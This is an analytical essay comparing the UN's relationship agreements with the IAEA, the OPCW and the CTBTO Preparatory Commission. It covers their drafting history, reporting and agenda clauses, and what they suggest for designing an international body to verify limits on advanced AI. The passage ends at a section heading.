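# Relationship agreements between the United Nations and the IAEA, OPCW and CTBTO, and their lessons for an international AI body

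## What a relationship agreement does, and where the three bodies stand

A relationship agreement is a treaty between the United Nations and another international organization. It sets out what the organization reports to the UN, what information each can ask of the other, and whose officials may attend whose meetings. The UN has concluded such agreements with organizations as different as the World Health Organization and the International Criminal Court. It also has one with each of three bodies that check whether states keep their promises about weapons: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). These three agreements differ in how closely they tie each body to the UN, and the founders of an international body to verify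 limits on advanced AI would face the same choice.

### The UN organs that matter

An organization that deals with the UN deals with several separate organs. The United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, sets their membership, voting rules and powers.

All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations, but it cannot order a state to do anything. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority. Under Article 12, the Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling unless the Council asks it to.

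The Security Council is much smaller than the General Assembly and has stronger powers. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it may order economic sanctions or take military action. Decisions need nine votes, and any permanent member can veto a decision by voting against it, except on procedural matters. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, but not when it votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. A permanent member suspected of a breach can therefore veto measures against itself.

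The General Assembly elects the 54 members of the Economic and Social Council for three-year terms. The Council commissions studies and makes recommendations on economic, social, health and similar matters, and it coordinates the work of organizations called specialized agencies.

The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff. The Security Council selects the Secretary-General every five years and the Assembly approves the choice, according to Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained*. UNCITRAL's *Establishment of the Advisory Centre within the United Nations System*, a paper by the secretariat of the UN's trade-law commission, notes that outside organizations' reports to the Assembly and notifications to the Security Council usually pass through the Secretary-General.

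### What each body verifies

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material and equipment to weapons. It does this through safeguards, a system of records, inspections and design checks. Under the IAEA Statute, safeguards apply to material and equipment that the Agency supplies, and to a state's other nuclear activities when the state requests it. Most safeguards work today results from such requests, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

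The OPCW verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its inspectors visit both weapons-related facilities and ordinary chemical plants. The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by the danger they pose as weapons and the extent of their civilian use. Riskier sites are more likely to need a facility agreement, which governs all later inspections of the site. The OPCW requires one for every weapons-related facility and every site that makes Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 2 plants need one unless the OPCW's staff and the state agree otherwise, and Schedule 3 plants normally don't need one.

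The test-ban Preparatory Commission monitors for nuclear explosions. Its International Monitoring System detects seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces, and sends the data to an International Data Centre. The Commission also prepares for on-site inspections by writing manuals, training inspectors and testing equipment, but no inspection can take place until the treaty is in force.

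The CTBTO is still a preparatory commission after thirty years because the test-ban treaty has not entered into force. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, and on 19 November the signatory states created the Commission to prepare for it to take effect. Their resolution keeps the Commission in existence until the end of the first Conference of the States Parties, at which it must hand its assets and functions to a permanent organization. The Conference cannot meet until the treaty enters into force, which requires all 44 states named in an annex to ratify it.

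The treaty cannot take effect until every state on that list ratifies it, however many other states do. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026, according to a CTBTO release carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, named the United States, Russia and China among the nuclear-armed states that refuse to ratify. The Commission therefore runs a working detection network for a treaty that no state can formally breach, because it is not yet in force.

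### Founding treaty and relationship agreement

States create an international organization by negotiating and ratifying a founding treaty, which gives it its powers, its duties and its member-state organs, the bodies in which governments sit and vote. The IAEA's organs are the General Conference of all members and the smaller Board of Governors, and the OPCW's are the Conference of the States Parties and the Executive Council. The test-ban Commission is unusual because it was created by a resolution of the signatories, which gives it standing as an international organization and authority to make agreements.

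A relationship agreement is made after the founding treaty, between the UN and the organization. It mostly sets out how the two will carry out duties already in that treaty, and sometimes it adds to them. It cannot give inspectors access to a laboratory or change who votes on a governing board.

The IAEA's duty to report to the Security Council comes from its 1956 Statute. Article III requires the Agency to report every year to the General Assembly and, "when appropriate", to the Security Council. It must also notify the Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence. Under Article XII, if a state breaks its safeguards obligations, the Board of Governors must report the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Article XVI settled part of the IAEA's relationship agreement with the UN in advance, by requiring it to provide for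 the regular reports under Article III and for the Agency to consider UN resolutions that concern it.

The IAEA printed the resulting agreement in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959). Article III repeats the Statute's reporting duties, in places nearly word for word. Article IX adds a duty to give the Security Council, on request, the information and assistance it needs to maintain or restore international peace. The Statute contains no duty that broad. Its closest equivalent is an obligation to report, on request, what the Agency has done about a UN resolution. Without the 1957 agreement, the IAEA would still have to report to the Council, but it would no longer have a general duty to answer the Council's requests.

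The relationship agreement also has to be read together with the Statute. The agreement requires "the Agency" to report non-compliance but does not specify which part of the Agency decides, or by what majority. Under the Statute, the Board of Governors decides by a simple majority of those voting. Changing that rule would require a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of the member states, each through its own constitutional process. Amending the relationship agreement requires only the approval of the General Conference and the UN General Assembly.

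For the UN side, the General Assembly approved all three agreements, but they took effect in different ways.

| Body | Approval by the body's members | Signature | Approval by the General Assembly | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 23 October 1957 | Not required for entry into force | 14 November 1957 | 14 November 1957 |
| Test-ban Preparatory Commission | 5 May 2000 | 26 May 2000 | 15 June 2000 | 15 June 2000 |
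| OPCW | 17 May 2001 | 17 October 2000 | 7 September 2001 | Provisionally on 17 October 2000; in force in 2001 |

The UN's agreement with the CTBTO Preparatory Commission (UN General Assembly, *Agreement to regulate the relationship between the United Nations and the Preparatory Commission*, 2000) entered into force as soon as both sides had approved it. Its agreement with the OPCW (UN General Assembly, *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, 2001) required both approval and an exchange of written notifications. To avoid a gap, the UN and the OPCW applied the agreement provisionally from the day they signed it, almost eleven months before the General Assembly approved it.

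A verification body can evidently start work, and keep working for years, without a relationship agreement. The OPCW was already sending out inspectors in 1997. The Assembly first invited the Secretary-General to arrange an agreement with it on 22 May of that year, more than three years before anyone signed one.

### Why none of the three is a specialized agency

The best-known organizations linked to the UN, such as the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization, are specialized agencies. Article 57 of the Charter reserves that status for intergovernmental bodies with wide responsibilities in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields". Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council makes an agreement with each agency, which the General Assembly must approve, and coordinates the agencies by consulting them and making recommendations.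 The Council may also arrange to receive regular reports from them, and the Assembly examines their administrative budgets.

This arrangement suits a health or labour organization better than a weapons inspectorate, whose most serious findings may point to a threat to the peace, which is the Security Council's business. The notes to the United Nations' *UN System Chart* (2015) state that the IAEA and the OPCW report to the Security Council and the General Assembly, while the Economic and Social Council coordinates the work of the specialized agencies at the level of governments. The IAEA was the least obvious case because it also promotes nuclear power and research, and its status was disputed in 1957. The question is now settled, and the UN System Chief Executives Board's *The Constitutional Background* states that the IAEA "is not a specialized agency within the meaning of the Charter".

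The UN now calls the IAEA, the OPCW and the test-ban Commission "related organizations". UNCITRAL explains that their agreements resemble those of the specialized agencies but fall outside Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter.

How close a body stands to the UN depends on the individual clauses of its agreement more than on the label "related organization". The March 2025 edition of the United Nations' *UN System Chart* describes related organizations as "separate and independent from the United Nations", but the same note applies to the specialized agencies. The World Health Organization, a specialized agency, is legally as separate from the UN as the OPCW is. The IAEA also resembles a specialized agency in several ways. It sends its annual budget to the UN so that the General Assembly can comment on the administrative side, and it belongs to the UN common system, a shared scheme of pay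 and staff conditions that covers most of the specialized agencies but neither the OPCW nor the test-ban Commission.

### How Security Council decisions reach an independent body

No relationship agreement can make a body completely separate from the UN. Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 48 adds that they must do so both directly and through their action in the international agencies they belong to. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those under any other treaty.

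The Council can influence a body over which it has no formal authority by binding the states that run it. Suppose the Council decided that UN members must arrange for inspectors to monitor a particular country's reactors. The IAEA is not a UN member, and Article 25 does not mention organizations. But the governments on the IAEA's Board of Governors are UN members, and they would have to use their votes there to pursue the decision.

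The Council can do so only when it adopts a decision. Its recommendations do not bind states, and a veto leaves them with no decision to carry out. The Council's legal route into the member-state organs is therefore strong when the five permanent members agree, but of no use when one of them protects the state in question. Founders of a new body need to plan for both situations.

### A test for dependence

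Here, an organization is autonomous if it can decide and act under its own founding treaty without another body's permission. It is dependent if a UN organ can stop or redirect its work, either by acting or by failing to act. We can better judge which of the two a body is by asking, for each clause, who can act under it, who can block that action, and what happens to the body's work if the UN does nothing. Phrases such as "autonomous international organization", which appear in both the IAEA and OPCW agreements, do not settle the question.

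The three agreements differ on access to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, from which an organization unsure of its legal powers may want an advisory opinion. The OPCW's Conference or Executive Council can propose a request, but under the OPCW's relationship agreement it goes ahead only if the General Assembly approves it. If the Assembly refuses or does nothing, there is no opinion. The OPCW therefore depends on the UN in the strict sense, but only narrowly, since its inspections continue in the meantime. In the 1957 agreement, the UN promised to take the action needed to enable the IAEA to seek opinions. The test-ban agreement requires the Commission to supply information to the Court but gives it no right to ask the Court anything.

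The IAEA's Board of Governors has a duty to report non-compliance, and no UN organ can stop it from doing so. If the Security Council then does nothing, the inspectors keep their rights of access, and the Agency can still cut off its own assistance, demand the return of materials it has supplied and suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. It cannot impose sanctions on the state's wider economy, with or without a relationship agreement, because its founding treaty never gave it that power.

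## The case for a close tie: the IAEA agreement of 1957

The IAEA's agreement is the oldest of the three and ties its organization most closely to the UN. Governments argued over the tie from 1954, when the Agency was still a proposal, until they approved the text in late 1957. Their arguments matter for an AI body because the IAEA's founders also had to decide how much say the rest of the world should have over a dangerous technology that only a few states possessed.

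### Early arguments for and against

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the General Assembly in December 1953. In November 1954 the Assembly's First Committee, which dealt with political and security questions, debated how to set one up. The United States and six other states had first proposed modelling the agency on the specialized agencies, but they removed that wording at the Soviet Union's suggestion. The United Nations' *First Committee, 723rd Meeting* (1954) records that several delegates welcomed the change and wanted a closer tie to the United Nations.

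The Philippine delegate said that atomic energy lay within the UN's province "almost as completely as collective security". Sweden's delegate thought the original draft had given the UN too small a part, and wanted the Assembly to consider the relationship before anyone settled the details of the agency's constitution. Burma's delegate was more concerned that a small group of states was drafting the agency's treaty while most of Asia and Latin America could only send in comments. He asked the group to make the agency "a genuine United Nations effort" and to keep the Secretary-General informed.

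The Philippines argued that the UN should watch over nuclear technology because the UN is responsible for peace and the technology threatens it. Burma wanted a close tie because every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, whereas only a few states took part in founding the agency. An AI body would probably face Burma's complaint too, since the companies that build the most advanced AI are concentrated in the United States and China.

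El Salvador's delegate saw no need for a link with the Security Council. He argued that the new agency would have nothing to do with banning weapons, and that the Council could act anyway if nuclear cooperation led to a dangerous dispute. He was troubled that the Soviet delegate kept describing the veto as the fundamental principle of collective security. Other delegates feared that vetoes in the Council might hamper the agency, but he thought this could happen only if the agency itself required unanimous decisions. He was wrong about the agency's work, because the Statute of 1956 made it responsible for running safeguards and reporting breaches. But he was right about the veto, because a veto in the Council cannot stop an organization whose own organs decide by majority and do not need the Council's approval.

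In 1955 the Soviet Union tried to place the Agency inside the UN. The Assembly was about to ask the Secretary-General to study the relationship between the two, and the Soviet delegation wanted him to assume that the Agency would be set up "within the framework of the United Nations". The First Committee rejected this by 40 votes to 11, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955). India and five other states proposed that the Assembly approve the Agency's constitution, receive its annual reports, and send it resolutions that it would have to consider. They did not press for a vote, but the final agreement included both the annual reports and the duty to consider resolutions. The Assembly never approved the constitution, because a separate conference of states adopted the Agency's Statute.

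### The American proposal and the word "aegis"

In March 1956 the United States set out in a paper what it wanted the agreement to contain. The United Nations (1956) issued the paper to the Secretary-General's Advisory Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy, which later negotiated the agreement for the UN. Seven governments sat on the committee (Brazil, Canada, France, India, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States), and Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld chaired it. The paper proposed making the IAEA a specialized agency, unlike the final agreement, and the two differ on other points too.

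| Matter | American proposal, March 1956 | Agreement of 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A specialized agency and "an autonomous international organization" | An agency "under the aegis of the United Nations as specified in this Agreement" and "an autonomous international organization" |
| Security Council decisions | The Agency has due regard to its members' duty to carry them out | No such clause |
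| Agenda items from the UN | The Agency includes appropriate items after consultation | The Director General must put them on the provisional agenda |
| Agenda items from the Agency | The Economic and Social Council and the Trusteeship Council include them | The Secretary-General brings them to the attention of the appropriate UN organ |

Article 48 of the Charter already binds governments to carry out Security Council decisions inside the Agency, so leaving the clause out did not free them from that duty. The clause would also have bound the Agency itself, including its staff. The 1957 agreement keeps only the Agency's duty to give the Council information and assistance (Article IX).

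The American paper had already described the Agency as autonomous "by virtue of its intergovernmental character and international responsibilities", and Article I.2 of the agreement repeats this wording almost exactly. The wording comes from a plan to make the IAEA a specialized agency, so it is not evidence that the drafters wanted the Agency to be more independent of the UN than specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization are.

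By May 1957 the label "specialized agency" was no longer in use. India's delegate recalled that the Assembly had decided, after a long discussion, to avoid it. The draft's Article I.1 instead placed the Agency "under the aegis of the United Nations", a phrase that committee members interpreted differently on 29 May. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting* (1957), the Soviet delegate said it showed that the Agency had "a much closer relationship" to the UN than the specialized agencies did, and concluded that it should have at least the same rights. Canada's delegate thought the phrase implied "the over-all authority of the United Nations".

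The text does not support Canada's reading. The Agency is under the UN's aegis only "as specified in this Agreement", so the UN has only the authority that the other articles give it. None of them lets a UN organ overrule the Board of Governors. Article I.1 also preserves the UN's own rights and responsibilities in atomic energy under the Charter, so the UN could continue its own work in the field whatever the Agency did.

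The committee met again that afternoon, and the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirty-First Meeting* (1957) contains further arguments for a close tie. Ralph Bunche, a UN Under-Secretary, said that the Assembly had specifically called for a closer relationship than the specialized agencies had. Hammarskjöld argued that international organizations wasted time and money by each building up a separate administration. When the committee turned to the Agency's budget, Brazil's delegate reported that some of the states setting up the Agency thought that sending the budget to the UN for comment would detract from the Agency's autonomy. France's delegate saw no conflict between the two, and the committee kept the requirement.

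### The dispute over "primarily"

The word "primarily" took up more of the morning meeting than any other point. The Preparatory Commission, the group of states setting up the IAEA, wanted the UN to recognize the Agency as "primarily responsible" for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Commission's president, Carlos Bernardes, was also Brazil's delegate on the Advisory Committee, so he presented the Agency's case to the committee negotiating for the UN.

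UN officials objected on behalf of the specialized agencies. One official explained that the UN's standard agreements carefully avoided defining an agency's responsibilities because the agencies' fields overlapped. The International Labour Organization was already worried that the IAEA would take over protecting workers in the atomic industry. Bunche added that teaching atomic subjects in schools was a matter for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and science. He said that the word "primarily" would make the other agencies' atomic work secondary, and that nothing in the Statute justified this.

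Most of the governments disagreed. The United Kingdom thought that the word described the Agency's position correctly, and Canada thought that it would not exclude anyone else from the field. France admitted that the Statute did not justify the word but liked it as a sign that the Agency should be the centre of atomic research. India thought the word unnecessary. Hammarskjöld acknowledged that the majority wanted to keep it but reserved his own position.

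At a joint meeting on 24 June, the committee and the Preparatory Commission approved the whole agreement except for the word "primarily". Bernardes and Hammarskjöld then agreed by letter to leave the word out and to put on record that the Agency "will have the leading position in this field", as the IAEA recounts in the protocol published with the agreement. The United Nations' *Draft Relationship Agreement* (1957), dated 23 July, has the clause in its final form. The IAEA's General Conference and the UN General Assembly both took note of the letters when they approved the agreement.

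The understanding had some effect. In July 1958 the Economic and Social Council asked the specialized agencies to bear in mind the IAEA's "leading position", and asked the IAEA to bear in mind the agencies' own responsibilities. This recognized the IAEA as the main body in its field but gave it no treaty right to precedence over the agencies.

This dispute was about which organization would do which work, not about inspections or the Security Council. The UN's own officials spoke for the specialized agencies. An AI body could expect similar resistance from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, which already have programmes on AI.

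### Following the UN's disarmament policies

In Article I.4, the Agency commits to following the UN's Purposes and Principles and to acting "in conformity with policies of the United Nations" that further safeguarded worldwide disarmament. It must also conform to any international agreements that result from those policies. In May 1957, the delegates discussed only how to word the reference to the Purposes and Principles.

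This clause could in theory turn the Assembly's recommendations on disarmament into obligations for the Agency. For example, if the Assembly adopted a policy against supplying enriched uranium to any state that refused inspection of all its nuclear sites, a government on the Board of Governors could argue that the Agency was obliged to follow it.

In practice the clause is weaker than that, because it covers only disarmament policies and gives no UN organ the power to rule that the Agency has departed from one. The Agency's own organs therefore decide what the clause requires. The Statute already contained the same undertaking, and the agreement made it a promise to the UN. A comparable clause for an AI body would need equally narrow limits. A promise to follow "UN policies on AI" could cover trade, development and human rights as well as safety, and opponents of an inspection could probably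 find a policy among them to cite against it.

### Reports and resolutions

Article III.1 repeats the Statute's reporting duties. The IAEA must report to the General Assembly at every regular session. It must also report to the Economic and Social Council on matters that concern the Council, but on no fixed timetable.

The lack of a timetable was a compromise. An earlier draft required reports to the Economic and Social Council only "when appropriate", which would have let the Agency decide whether to report at all. Some members of the Preparatory Commission wanted annual reports. The Commission deleted "when appropriate" without adding "annual", and the Advisory Committee accepted the change.

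The Agency soon began reporting to the Assembly. The General Conference approved the agreement three weeks before it took effect, and on the same day it authorized the Board to prepare a report for that year's Assembly, according to the IAEA's *Report to the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1957). Sterling Cole, the Agency's first Director General, presented the second report in person on 30 October 1958, and the IAEA noted that delegates from thirteen countries joined the debate. These reports gave governments without a seat on the Board a regular occasion to question or criticize the Agency in public.

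Under Article V, the Agency must consider any resolution about it that the Assembly or one of the UN's Councils adopts. If asked, it must report what it or its members have done as a result. It does not have to do what the resolution recommends, and any action it takes must be "in accordance with the Statute", so a resolution cannot give it new powers.

The UN Secretariat wanted the Agency to give resolutions "prompt consideration". The American delegate pointed out that a resolution might arrive when none of the Agency's organs was in session. The committee agreed to call for promptness in a separate sentence, but that sentence is not in the final text. The Agency therefore must consider resolutions and, if asked, account for its response, but it has no deadline.

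### Agenda items and the question of equality

Under Article VIII, each organization can propose subjects for the other to discuss. The sharpest exchange about whether the two were equals concerned this provision. The UN Secretariat's draft required the Agency to put the UN's items on its agenda, but it required the Secretary-General only to bring the Agency's items to the attention of UN organs.

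Bernardes wanted the Secretary-General to place the Agency's items on the Assembly's provisional agenda. Hammarskjöld replied that the Charter did not allow him to commit to this. Bernardes then proposed that each side merely "consider" the other's items. He said the draft prejudged the Agency's rules of procedure, which had not yet been written, and committed its General Conference, Board and Director General in advance.

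Bunche doubted that "absolute reciprocity and equality" between the UN and the Agency was necessary or sound. Bernardes answered that full reciprocity was not essential but should exist wherever possible. Hammarskjöld pointed out that the specialized agencies had accepted the same obligation and that the Agency would work under the UN's aegis. Canada's delegate then spoke of the UN's overall authority. India and the United States supported Hammarskjöld, and the committee approved the article.

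The final text is nevertheless closer to what Bernardes wanted. The Director General must put the UN's items on the *provisional* agenda, a draft that an organ adopts or changes when it meets. The Board of Governors can therefore decline to discuss an item from the UN, just as the Assembly can decline one from the Agency. Some inequality remains, because the UN's items go onto the draft agenda automatically, whereas the Agency's items depend on the Secretary-General's authority.

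The American plan of 1956 would have treated the Agency more equally on agenda items, by requiring two UN organs, the Economic and Social Council and the Trusteeship Council (which supervised territories on their way to self-government), to include the Agency's items. The final agreement does not guarantee the Agency a place on any UN agenda, but it lets the Agency propose items to the Assembly and the Security Council, which the American plan did not. This is probably the better arrangement for an organization that might one day have to raise a threat to the peace.

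### The Economic and Social Council's request of 1958

On 31 July 1958 the Economic and Social Council adopted a resolution expressing "the hope" that the IAEA would "find it appropriate" to send it an annual report. The resolution cited Article III.1 of the agreement and the Council's responsibility under the Charter for coordinating the work of the specialized agencies.

Cole replied in a note to the General Conference, the IAEA's *Arrangements for a Possible Report to the Economic and Social Council* (1958). He accepted that Article V obliged the Agency to consider the resolution, and that the Agency had to report to the Council on matters within the Council's competence. But he wrote that nothing required those reports to be regular, and that the resolution did not in itself create a legal obligation to report annually. The General Conference was free to authorize annual reports.

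The drafting history supports Cole, since the Preparatory Commission had considered annual reports and left them out. The IAEA was also not a specialized agency, so the Council could not use its Charter power to arrange regular reports and had to rely on the wording of the relationship agreement.

Cole thought that if the Agency joined the UN's main technical assistance programme, as its Board had recommended, it would probably have enough matters of common interest with the Council to justify an annual report to it. He also expected the Council's coordinating role to be useful to the Agency. He wanted any such report to supplement the annual report to the Assembly, not duplicate it. The Board would prepare the Council report, and the General Conference would have to approve it.

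The request was a mild test of the agreement, because the Council only expressed a hope and the subject was paperwork. A demand that the Agency call off an inspection would have been a far more serious test. Still, the case shows that when a UN organ asked for more than the text required, the Agency had to consider the request, and its own members decided whether to grant it.

### What the close tie gained and cost

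In his note, Cole also identified one of the main benefits of the Agency's position. The specialized agencies sent their annual reports to the Economic and Social Council, whereas the IAEA reported directly to the General Assembly, so every UN member could discuss the Agency's work each year. This partly answered Burma's complaint, since states that had no part in founding the Agency could at least question how it was run.

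Most of that benefit came from the Statute, which already required the annual report. In its articles on status, reports, resolutions and agendas, the relationship agreement mainly added recognition of the Agency as the responsible body in its field and the Agency's right to propose items to UN organs.

The agreement gave the Agency mostly administrative duties. The Agency has to consider UN resolutions, account for its response when asked, and put the UN's items on its draft agendas. Under Article XX it must also tell the UN about any formal agreement with another intergovernmental organization before concluding it. The Preparatory Commission had tried to remove this advance-notice requirement. A UN official defended it by saying the UN had never intervened after receiving such a notice, and Hammarskjöld insisted on keeping it. None of these duties requires the Agency to wait for the UN's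 permission, so the agreement made it answerable to the UN in these matters without making it dependent.

The tie is also hard to loosen. The agreement has no article on withdrawal, and the Agency cannot amend it without the General Assembly's approval. Sharma, then a member of the IAEA's staff, argued in his 1995 overview *The IAEA and the UN family* that major changes would also require amendments to the Statute and the Charter. That seems right for the provisions on reports and resolutions, which the Statute requires the agreement to include. But the two organizations could agree to change the provisions on agenda items and advance notice without amending either document.

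France's delegate said in May 1957 that the committee was negotiating with an agency that did not yet exist, and that nobody knew how it would divide its work with the other agencies. The terms took effect that November anyway, and they still govern the relationship. The founders of an AI body may also have to negotiate before they know exactly what its inspectors will do. They would be safer leaving out an uncertain duty and adding it later, because the new body could not remove it without the UN's consent.

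## The case for a tie run by member states: the OPCW agreement

The governments that set up the OPCW wanted to decide for themselves what it told the UN. Under the agreement signed in October 2000, the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, sends regular reports to the UN only with a mandate from the Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments.

### Why inspected governments want control

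A government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention opens military sites and private chemical plants to foreign inspectors. By the end of 1997, members had declared 265 plant sites for Schedule 2 chemicals, 394 for Schedule 3 chemicals and 3,589 for other organic chemicals, according to *Progress in The Hague* (1998), The CBW Conventions Bulletin's quarterly review of the OPCW's work. Inspectors may learn trade secrets or details of a country's defences.

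The argument for member control is that governments accept this exposure because every other member accepts it too and all of them follow the same confidentiality rules. In November 1998 the Convention had 121 members and the UN had 185, so a report to the General Assembly would have reached dozens of governments that had accepted no chemical inspections. In the Security Council, the five permanent members could use information about other states while vetoing any action against themselves. On this view, governments that lose their say over where the findings go will stop letting inspectors into sensitive places.

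Members were cautious in the OPCW's first years. *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* reported in September 1998 that, by mid-July, they had classified 82 per cent of the 23,607 pages of declaration material they had submitted, and that 78 per cent of the 232 final inspection reports were marked "Protected" or "Highly Protected". When the Director-General asked members to let him name them in his reports on verification, only a few agreed. Kelle (1998), in *CWC Update*, described governments asking for copies of inspectors' notebooks, which the Executive Council allowed although the Convention protects inspectors' papers. Kelle (1999), in *Problems and Prospects of CWC Implementation After the Fourth Session*, noted that some governments also insisted that they, not the OPCW's staff, should judge whether a state was complying.

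Governments were wary of sharing information even with one another. In 1999 the United States and Italy proposed a format that would code and mask sensitive details in reports to members. The CBW Conventions Bulletin explained that the reports would then contain too little to justify a challenge inspection, which one member can demand at another's site, or to start a political confrontation in the Council.

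This evidence supports giving member states control over detailed findings, but it does not show that a general yearly report to the UN would have driven them away. States have continued to admit IAEA inspectors even though the Agency reports to the General Assembly every year, so their consent probably depends more on who sees confidential material than on who approves a general account of the organization's work.

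### What the wording changes

The OPCW agreement covers much of the same ground as the IAEA's, but it gives the UN a weaker claim on several points.

| Matter | IAEA agreement, 1957 | OPCW agreement, signed 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "Under the aegis of the United Nations"; "an autonomous international organization" | No mention of "aegis"; "an independent, autonomous international organization" |
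| UN disarmament policies | The Agency acts "in conformity with" them | The OPCW acts "with due regard to" them |
| Regular reports | To the General Assembly at every regular session, and to the Security Council when appropriate | To both, through the Secretary-General, "as appropriate and as duly mandated by the Executive Council" |
| UN resolutions | The Agency considers them and, if asked, reports what it or its members have done | The Director-General passes them to the relevant OPCW organs and reports back on any OPCW action "as appropriate" |
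| Agenda items from the UN | The Director General must put them on the provisional agenda | The Director-General brings them to the attention of the appropriate organ |

Dropping "aegis" changed little in law, since the word had given the UN no extra authority. The new reference to the Convention matters more, because Article I states that the OPCW is independent "by virtue of the Convention". The UN is therefore recognizing a status that the founding treaty had already conferred, and the OPCW would keep that status if the relationship agreement ended. Article III commits both organizations to coordinate their work "where applicable" and to avoid duplication, but it puts no UN organ in charge of this.

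"Due regard" requires the OPCW to take the UN's disarmament policies into account, but not to follow them. In May 2000, the OPCW's Conference gave Russia more time to destroy the first one per cent of its most dangerous chemical weapons. If the General Assembly had already adopted a policy that no state should miss a destruction deadline, the Conference could have weighed that policy and still granted the extension. Under the IAEA's 1957 wording, opponents could have argued that the extension broke a promise to the UN.

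**Regular reports.** Article IV.1 requires the Director-General to keep the UN informed of the OPCW's routine activities and to report regularly, as mandated by the Council. The Council's mandate seems to be needed only for the regular reports, so the staff can probably answer everyday questions from UN officials without asking the Council first. Unlike the IAEA Statute, the Convention does not require an annual report to the General Assembly, so if the Council gives no mandate, the UN has no treaty right to a regular report.

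These reports go through the Secretary-General, who has no power under the agreement to edit or withhold them. But Article IV.1 sets no deadline for passing them on, though elsewhere in the same article the two organizations promise to send each other "promptly" any reports on their joint activities.

The Council's control also has an exception. When it decides to give a member extra help after a chemical attack or the threat of one, the Director-General must send the Secretary-General both the decision and the staff's investigation report. Once the Council decides to help, it has no separate say over whether the UN sees the report.

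Article VIII covers only resolutions of the General Assembly and the Security Council, so the Economic and Social Council, which asked the IAEA for an annual report in 1958, could not use it to ask the OPCW for one. The Director-General must bring a resolution to the attention of the OPCW's organs, but the article does not oblige them to consider it. It also does not require the Director-General to report what individual members have done about the resolution. The clause is stricter than the IAEA's in one respect, because the Director-General is meant to report back without being asked, although the words "as appropriate" leave room to decide when a reply is needed.

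The OPCW obtained the equality on agenda items that Bernardes had sought for the IAEA in 1957. Its Director-General and the UN Secretary-General have the same duty to bring the other organization's items to the attention of the appropriate organ.

### Why the negotiation took more than three years

In resolution 51/230 of May 1997, the General Assembly invited the Secretary-General to arrange an agreement with the OPCW. By April 1998 the OPCW's Executive Council had its own draft, but Director-General José Bustani warned the Council that the UN was unlikely to agree to it. He said parts of the draft were inconsistent with UN legal practice, though the CBW Conventions Bulletin does not record which parts. He also said members should treat the agreement as a practical arrangement between the two secretariats, not a political one. The Council approved the draft anyway and authorized him to negotiate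 on that basis.

Bustani's view would have left the relationship largely to officials in The Hague and New York, but the Council's decision kept it with governments, which had set the terms from which their chief official had to negotiate.

The talks went better than he had predicted. In June he reported that agreement was almost within reach, and by September both secretariats had formally cleared a text of sixteen articles. The OPCW's Conference of the States Parties was due to approve it at its third session in November 1998, but could not agree. Kelle reported that one member, which he did not name, thought the draft delegated too much authority to the Security Council. The OPCW's *Report of the Third Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (1998) gives no reason, recording only "intensive consultations" and no final decision.

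A single objection could hold up the agreement because members preferred to decide by consensus. The Executive Council had voted only once by then, on the Director-General's terms of appointment. Kelle regretted the delay because OPCW inspectors were travelling on UN passports and needed an agreement to keep using them.

The Conference sent the text back to the Executive Council. In February 1999 the Council took note of correspondence with the UN's Legal Counsel and asked its chairman to help members reach a decision, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (1999). The Council approved a revised draft on 29 April, which the Conference endorsed on 2 July. The Conference did not want to reopen the text, but its decision (OPCW, 1999) authorized its chairman to consult the UN about it.

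The chairman, István Gyarmati of Hungary, took the draft to the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Legal Affairs and reported to the Council in May 2000. The CBW Conventions Bulletin reported that the Council put off its decision again, hoping to settle the matter in June. The Council authorized Bustani to sign on 1 September, and he and Louise Fréchette, the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, signed the agreement on 17 October.

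Articles I, III, IV.1 and VIII stayed almost word for word the same between the July 1999 draft and the text in the Council's decision of September 2000 (OPCW, 2000). The main changes concerned the UN's right to request information and the confidentiality clause. This suggests that the UN had little objection to the Council's control over regular reports, and that the final bargaining was about what the UN could ask for on its own initiative.

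The delay therefore had more than one cause. The Executive Council took eleven months after the Assembly's invitation to give Bustani a mandate. The objection at the third session added more than seven months, and another fourteen passed between the Conference's endorsement and permission to sign.

Meanwhile, the OPCW had completed or begun 739 inspections by the end of May 2000. It could even work with the UN without an agreement. In July 1999, after discussions in the Security Council, an OPCW team went to Baghdad to close a chemical laboratory belonging to the UN commission that was dismantling Iraq's weapons programmes. The team also destroyed any samples it found.

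### How regular reports reach the UN

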